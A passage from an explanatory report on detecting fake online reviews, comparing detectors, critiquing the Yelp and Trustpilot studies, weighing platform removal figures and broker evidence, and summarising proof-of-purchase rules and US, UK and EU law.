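| An older graph-based detector | 91.7% | 69.2% |
| Gambetti and Han's text-based detector | 91.6% | 64.8% |
| He and colleagues' network method | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| FraudSquad | 68.6% | 60.1% |

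FraudSquad's recall was 96% to 99% on the simulated campaigns but 60% in this test, even though Lu and colleagues trained it on JD.com's own reviews. This is the best evidence so far that its success depended on the simulation, but the comparison has flaws. Lu and colleagues used the same text-and-image model in every detector that needed one, so FraudSquad probably ran without the BERT lists it was designed for. They also had an interest in JARVIS performing well, and they do not explain who labelled the reviews. Labels from JD.com's own moderation would favour systems that resemble it.

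Leaving out the connected accounts, devices and other entities reduced JARVIS's performance more than leaving out the related reviews did. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) describes a retrieval system that has no such records and so cannot detect that several accounts share a phone. It searches 768,683 labelled Yelp reviews for similar wording and passes the matches to Llama 3.1, together with the classification from a trained text-based detector. After some extra training, the system reached an F-score of 0.90 on a sample of product reviews, half of them machine-generated. The 2022 detector based on RoBERTa had scored 0.97 on such reviews. Retrieval made the flags more precise and let the language model explain its classifications, but overall performance stayed about the same.

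JARVIS is the only detector in this section that was also tested on live data. JD.com ran it on its shopping site, where customers post more than 1.5 million reviews a day, and compared it with the existing system. JARVIS found 27% more deceptive reviews, and its precision, as judged by staff, was 2.2% higher. Staff needed 75% less time to check a case. They accepted 96.4% of the explanations, meaning they judged the verdict right and the evidence convincing.

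The 27% increase in deceptive reviews found does not establish recall, because nobody can count the fakes that both systems missed, which may include those from slow campaigns. To save computing power, JARVIS examines reviews only when the site's statistics look abnormal or a staff member requests a check. A campaign that posts one fake a day might never trigger a check, even if many of its accounts share a phone.

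Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the deceptive reviews were machine-generated. JARVIS uses wording to find similar reviews, and a language model can vary that wording without changing which devices posted the reviews. The live test did not measure how often JARVIS still finds those devices when every review in a campaign is worded differently.

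## What platforms and fake-review markets show

JD.com's staff could check a flagged review against the site's records of accounts and devices. Outsiders can run a detector on a platform's public reviews but can seldom find out whether its flags are correct. Gambetti and Han ran their detector on Yelp reviews of New York restaurants, and it flagged 8.48% as machine-generated.

### A detector on Yelp's published reviews

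Gambetti and Han collected 447,295 reviews of 5,959 restaurants. About a fifth came from Yelp's "elite" users, frequent contributors whom Yelp vets, and the researchers assumed these reviews were customers' real opinions. They had GPT-3 write a new review from each of 12,000 elite reviews, then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small public language model, to tell the originals from GPT-3's versions. On the fifth of the data they kept for testing, the fine-tuned model had 95.8% precision and 95.2% recall.

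Gambetti and Han then applied the detector to 131,266 reviews by other users, all posted after 2020 and still on display after Yelp's own filtering. It flagged about 11,100. They conclude that up to 8.48% of these reviews were fakes written by AI.

The test results point to a lower figure. Half of the test reviews were generated, so the precision and recall imply that the detector also flagged about 4.2% of the human-written ones. If it made errors at the same rates on the other users' reviews, the share b that a machine really wrote follows from

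8.48% = 95.2% × b + 4.2% × (1 − b)

which gives b = 4.7%. Nearly half of the flags would then be false alarms. A false alarm rate of 8.48%, about double the rate in the test, would explain all the flags even if a person had written every review.

A rate that high is plausible, because the detector was trained on elite reviews averaging about 140 words and then applied to much shorter ones. Gambetti and Han estimated reading times from character counts, and their figures imply that the flagged reviews averaged only about 195 characters, compared with 355 for the rest. Text-based detectors tend to misclassify short, honest reviews full of stock phrases as machine-written. The flagged reviews were also slightly less predictable than the others, as measured by perplexity, although generated text is usually more predictable. This pattern reversed only when the researchers raised the cutoff above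 0.7. At the strictest cutoff, 0.99, the detector flagged 0.10% of the reviews, or about 130.

The reviews are from 2021 and 2022, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT's release. An estimate of 5% or 8% is surprisingly high for that period, and it is weak evidence of the rate in later years.

Gambetti and Han also compared the reviewers and restaurants behind the two groups:

| Average | Flagged | Not flagged |
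|---|---:|---:|
| Star rating of the review | 4.37 | 3.94 |
| Reviewer's number of reviews | 33 | 44 |
| Reviewer's photos | 32 | 67 |
| Reviewer's friends | 66 | 71 |
| Restaurant's average rating | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Restaurant's number of reviews | 788 | 744 |
| Restaurant's customer visits | 2,866 | 3,004 |

The visits come from mobile phone location data for 2021 to mid-2022. Chain restaurants and expensive ones were no more or less likely to have flagged reviews.

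The detector used only the text, yet the accounts behind the flagged reviews were less active and gave higher ratings, as accounts in a paid campaign often do. This fits the activity signals from the 2010s, but false alarms could produce the same pattern. An honest newcomer who writes "Great food, friendly staff" also has few reviews, gives five stars and writes the sort of text that the detector may flag by mistake. Researchers can safely compare groups of unverified flags when the false alarms are unrelated to the property they are comparing, but here the two are probably related.

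Elite status may also have become a less reliable sign that a person wrote a review. In ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Max Spero said that many of the AI-generated reviews he found on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn the elite badge. This was his own evaluation, and he runs Pangram Labs, which sells detection software. If he is right, some machine-generated reviews on Yelp are meant to improve the reviewer's standing rather than a restaurant's, and the reviewers may well have eaten the meals.

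### Reviews after a new model comes out

Lerman and colleagues studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without classifying them individually. They looked for changes around ten dates when OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. If people use language models to write fake reviews, a cheaper or better model should affect the reviews that follow.

Trustpilot labels some reviews as verified, which is supposed to mean that it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues assumed that fraudsters rarely post verified reviews. They could then use them to subtract changes that had nothing to do with fraud, such as a company having a bad week. This method is called difference-in-differences:

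effect = (U after − U before) − (V after − V before)

U is the average for a company's unverified reviews, and V is the average for its verified ones, over the seven days before or after the date. If the share of one-star reviews rises from 26% to 27% among the unverified reviews and from 10% to 10.4% among the verified ones, the effect is 0.6 percentage points.

The real effects were smaller. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points, and the average rating fell by 0.017 stars. If the rise in one-star reviews applied evenly to all the unverified reviews in those ten weeks, it would amount to roughly 1,900 extra one-star reviews.

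New models produced nearly all of this change. Price cuts alone had no clear effect, which makes sense because review text was already so cheap. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using the new models mainly to attack competitors, but they note that Trustpilot may be better at removing businesses' praise of themselves, which would leave the attacks visible.

The study also provides some evidence that companies became slightly more likely to receive 20 or more unverified reviews in one day after the ten dates, with the increase peaking around the third day. Across all ten dates, the increase was about 4 cases per 100,000 company-days, compared with a normal level of roughly 60, and was only marginally significant. The evidence was stronger for the four dates on which OpenAI released a model and nothing else.

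If language models wrote those reviews, their organisers still posted them in bursts, although Yao and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that automation would make bursts disappear. But the method can only find sudden changes. A campaign that posts one review a day all year adds the same number of reviews before and after each date, so it cancels out.

It is safer to call Lerman and colleagues' results suggestive, although the researchers describe them as causal evidence and a lower bound on AI activity. They did not identify any single review as machine-generated, and they found no significant change in the reviews' length or similarity to each other. Trustpilot's filtering may have changed at the same time, though the researchers consider this less likely because the effects were concentrated in the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. A new model might also have helped honest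 but unhappy customers write complaints they would not otherwise have written. The study does not estimate how many reviews on the site are machine-generated, because it measures only the response to each new model and not the starting level.

### What the platforms count

Platforms have the accounts, devices and deleted reviews that outsiders lack. Their latest published figures are:

| Platform | Year | Reported action | Share of submissions |
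|---|---:|---|---:|
| Trustpilot | 2025 | Removed 7.8 million fake reviews | 11% |
| Yelp | 2025 | Removed about 2.4 million reviews | 11% |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | Stopped or removed 2.7 million fake reviews | 8–9% |
| Google Maps | 2025 | Blocked or removed 292 million reviews | Up to 23% |
| Amazon | 2025 | Blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | Unknown |

These numbers can't be used to rank the platforms by amount of fraud, because each company counts something different. Google counts every review that breaks its policies, not only fake ones. Yelp counts reviews that were removed when it closed the accounts that posted them, and excludes the 17% of reviews that its software did not recommend but left visible.

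Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that software made 91% of the 2025 removals and that more than 200 specialists handle the complex cases. The 91% doesn't account for fake reviews that Trustpilot missed, so it doesn't support NewsIreland.EU's description of the automated systems as catching over 90% of the fake feedback.

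What the removals imply about the real number of fakes depends on recall, which nobody outside the company knows. If b is the share of submissions that are fake, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

share removed = r × b + f × (1 − b)

Even if Trustpilot removes no honest reviews, its removal of 11% of submissions is consistent with different amounts of fraud. If it catches every fake, 11% of submissions are fake and none remain on the site. If it catches 80% of fakes, about 14% of submissions are fake, and so are about 3% of the reviews it publishes. If it catches half, the figures are 22% and 12%.

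An increase in removals is just as ambiguous. Tripadvisor caught more than twice as many fake reviews in 2024 as in 2022, and NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that a company executive attributed this to better detection and stricter policy. At Yelp, the share of reviews removed rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025 and attributes the increase mainly to fake airline phone support lines, so much of the rise in removals may have little to do with restaurants buying positive reviews.

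Yelp and Tripadvisor also count machine-generated text. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, about 2.3% of the reviews it received. Tripadvisor (2025) flagged and removed 214,000 in 2024, or 0.7%. These shares depend on how hard each company looked and how well its detector worked, so they don't measure how common such reviews are. They don't measure fraud either, because Yelp forbids reviewers to write with outside AI tools at all, and Ana's account of her real dinner would break its rules.

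Trustpilot has warned that "bad actors" are using AI to increase the scale of their deception, but a count of removed reviews does not show how many a language model wrote. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), the blog post in which Google announced its figures, mentions AI only as a defence. Google uses its Gemini models to check suggested changes to place names.

### The signals platforms say they use

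The companies describe their defences mostly in terms of activity. Amazon says it uses thousands of data points, including an account's relations to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. It checks each review before publication, and says investigators look for further signals when its software's result is inconclusive. Amazon reported more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, 250 million in 2023 and 275 million in 2024. For 2025 it reported "hundreds of millions", which is too vague to compare with the earlier totals.

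Trustpilot's software looks for unusual reviewing activity and coordinated behaviour, according to the company documents that Lerman and colleagues cite. Anoop Joshi, then Trustpilot's chief trust officer, discussed "why pattern detection beats content checks" in a podcast interview with Hughes, *Trustpilot vs AI-Generated Fraud*. Tripadvisor's software passed 87.8% of reviews in 2024, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators, according to a summary in 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025).

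Yelp's warnings show that some activity signals still work. In 2025 it put warnings on 363 business pages after finding either many suspicious positive reviews from one network address or reviews by people who might belong to a group that trades them. Some organisers of fake reviews therefore still post from a shared address, years after language models made review text easy to vary. The figure can't show how many others have stopped.

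Bursts of reviews are also still common, but often nobody organises them. In 2025, Yelp issued over 1,190 alerts for businesses that had attracted public attention and then received a flood of reviews from people who had never been customers. Three quarters of the incidents behind these alerts came from viral posts on social media. A detector that looks for bursts can find these reviews, which are fake in the regulators' sense even though nobody paid for them and posting them required no software. Google similarly responds to a sudden spike of spam reviews by removing them, pausing new reviews of the business, and telling the owner and the public why.

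Relying on activity disadvantages honest newcomers. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal and Pacheco, 2025) found that Yelp's software was disproportionately likely not to recommend reviews by users with few friends and reviews. Some of these users may be fraudsters, so the disparity alone does not prove that the software is wrong. But an honest person's first review looks much like one from a single-use account, so a platform that responds to better fake text by trusting established accounts more will hide more first reviews.

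Amazon argues that outsiders who try to identify fake reviews lack the data that would reveal abuse, according to ABC News. They do lack that data, which explains some of the poor results on public data. It also means the public has to trust the platforms' account of their own success. In *Five Stars Only*, a paper for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) questions whether platforms have a financial incentive to leave some fake reviews in place. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has such an incentive but has made no finding against the company.

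### How fake reviews are sold

Osborne describes two ways to buy fake reviews. Sellers and business owners can recruit reviewers directly, often on Facebook, by offering free products or commissions. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied this arrangement among Amazon sellers. Businesses can also use a review broker, a specialised website that coordinates "individuals or bots" to post the reviews. Many of the people involved are outside Canada, which makes the trade hard for Canadian regulators to reach. Osborne also reports that brokers have developed increasingly sophisticated ways to avoid detection.

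The phrase "individuals or bots" does not specify how much of the work software now does, and the best evidence from the platforms concerns people. Yelp found more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals trying to trade or pay for reviews in 2025, 45% more than the year before. It reported many of them to the sites where they advertised, such as Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, which took action in 60% of cases. It also closed nearly 2,000 accounts for review exchanges and similar activity. An organiser with a good supply of automated accounts would not need to advertise for reviewers.

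Much of the fraud on Tripadvisor also involved people with a real connection to the business. "Review boosting", in which a business or its staff promote themselves, made up 54% of the fake review activity Tripadvisor detected in 2024. The company removed 360,000 reviews that it linked to schemes in which businesses reward employees for collecting praise. Employees can solicit such reviews without a language model, although the customers who write them might use one.

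Such evidence probably exaggerates the share of human work. Recruitment posts are public, so investigators can find them, while an organiser who runs accounts with software can keep the whole operation private. The increase in recruitment that Yelp found may also reflect more thorough searching.

Investigators can avoid some of this uncertainty by buying reviews themselves. Which?, a British consumer organisation, signed up with review brokers undercover and got fake reviews published on Google for a business that did not exist. Google had told it that automated systems scan every review before publication. A broker also sold it Trustpilot reviews, which appeared more slowly than those on Google.

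The organisation that ordered the reviews knows they are fake, whatever the platform decides about them, so this method gives better labels than Yelp's filter can. It is also direct evidence that ordinary brokers can get past deployed detectors at least some of the time. But a few purchases can't establish how often this happens or whether the reviews would have stayed up.

The slower delivery on Trustpilot resembles the gradual schedule that researchers consider one of the main advantages of automation, but a broker can also get it by telling paid workers when to post. A fraudster may use software for the text, the schedule, the accounts or all of them, so a slow campaign with varied wording is not necessarily the work of bots.

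Platforms have also pursued the brokers. In 2023, Amazon took legal action against more than 150 people and companies in the United States, China and Europe over review abuse. In 2024, it sued the operators of Bigboostup.com, accusing the site of selling fake reviews (Amazon, 2024). Closing a broker stops its future campaigns whether people or machines write the reviews, and the broker's records can identify clients and accounts that no detector had flagged.

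### Asking for proof of purchase

A platform can check whether the reviewer bought the product. Because this check relies on neither the review's text nor the account's history, better language models do not weaken it, and it works even on an account's first review. Requiring a purchase also makes a fake review more expensive, and the order leaves a payment record and often a delivery address that the platform can compare across accounts.

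But a purchase proves only that somebody paid, so a review can be misleading even when the platform's record of the sale is accurate. The Amazon sellers who recruited on Facebook refunded their reviewers' purchases. A competitor can buy one cheap item just to complain about it. A real hotel guest can accept a free night in return for describing better service than they received.

The word "verified" can also mean less than customers assume. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after finding that the company had not adequately checked whether reviews were authentic, including those it labelled as verified (*Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice*, 2026). According to ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, one complaint when the case began was that reviews collected through Trustpilot's invitation tools got the label automatically,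 even without objective evidence of a purchase. Trustpilot disputed the authority's conclusions and said it would appeal.

This finding also affects the study by Lerman and colleagues, who used verified reviews as their comparison group. If fraudsters could get the verified label, fake reviews might have increased in both groups after a new model came out, and the difference between the groups would understate the increase.

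The Italian authority also objected that businesses could choose which customers to invite. A shop that invites only its happiest customers can have a misleading average rating even if every review is genuine. In Lerman and colleagues' data, before the dates they studied, a company's unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than its verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews was 26 percentage points higher. Fake attacks may explain some of this gap, but so may selective invitations and unhappy customers who prefer to remain anonymous.

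Suppose that 60% of a company's reviews are verified and average 4.60 stars, and the other 40% average 3.56. Its overall rating is 4.18, also the average for all the Trustpilot reviews in the study. If the site published only verified reviews, the rating would rise to 4.60 although nothing about the company had changed. The rule would remove many fake complaints along with real ones, and customers couldn't easily tell which it had removed more of.

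An open platform would lose other reviews too. About 40% of the Trustpilot reviews in the study, or 5.6 million over two years, were unverified. On Yelp and Google Maps, people review restaurants, parks and plumbers they found and paid elsewhere. Ana paid a waiter at the Copper Pot, so a strict rule would exclude her. It would also exclude someone who received a product as a gift and a customer whom a shop turned away, although both could write an honest review.

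Sites can instead show verified and unverified reviews separately, or give verified ones more weight in the average. This keeps Ana's review while telling readers that the platform can't confirm her visit. It works only if the "verified" label is based on evidence and the platform explains which reviewers could get it.

### What the law requires

The main rules on fake reviews in the United States, Britain and the European Union apply whether a person or a language model wrote the text. They differ more in what they require of sites that publish reviews.

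The FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews has been in force in the United States since October of that year. When the FTC announced the rule, it named AI-generated fake reviews as an example of what is prohibited. The rule lets the agency seek fines from businesses that write, sell or knowingly buy fake reviews. It does not make a site responsible merely for hosting other people's reviews, so it creates no general duty to look for fakes.

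In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires any business that publishes consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and those that do not disclose a payment. These provisions took effect in April 2025. Business Quarter points out that they cover ordinary shops that display customer feedback as well as specialised review sites. The law does not specify a detector or an error rate. Osborne reports that the CMA, which enforces it, has investigated several of the largest platforms over fake reviews.

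Since May 2022, EU rules have forbidden businesses to submit or commission fake reviews. A business that shows reviews must also tell consumers whether and how it checks that the reviews come from real customers. It may not claim that they do unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. The rules therefore treat a site that says it does no checks differently from one that advertises verified reviews.

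Draft guidelines from Italy's competition authority show how a national authority may interpret these duties. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the guidelines list verification, traceability and anomaly detection as measures that businesses should adopt, with the details depending on the type of service. Verification means checking whether the reviewer was a customer, and activity-based detectors do the anomaly detection. Under the guidelines, a business should also disclose how it collects reviews, selects which to publish and calculates the average.
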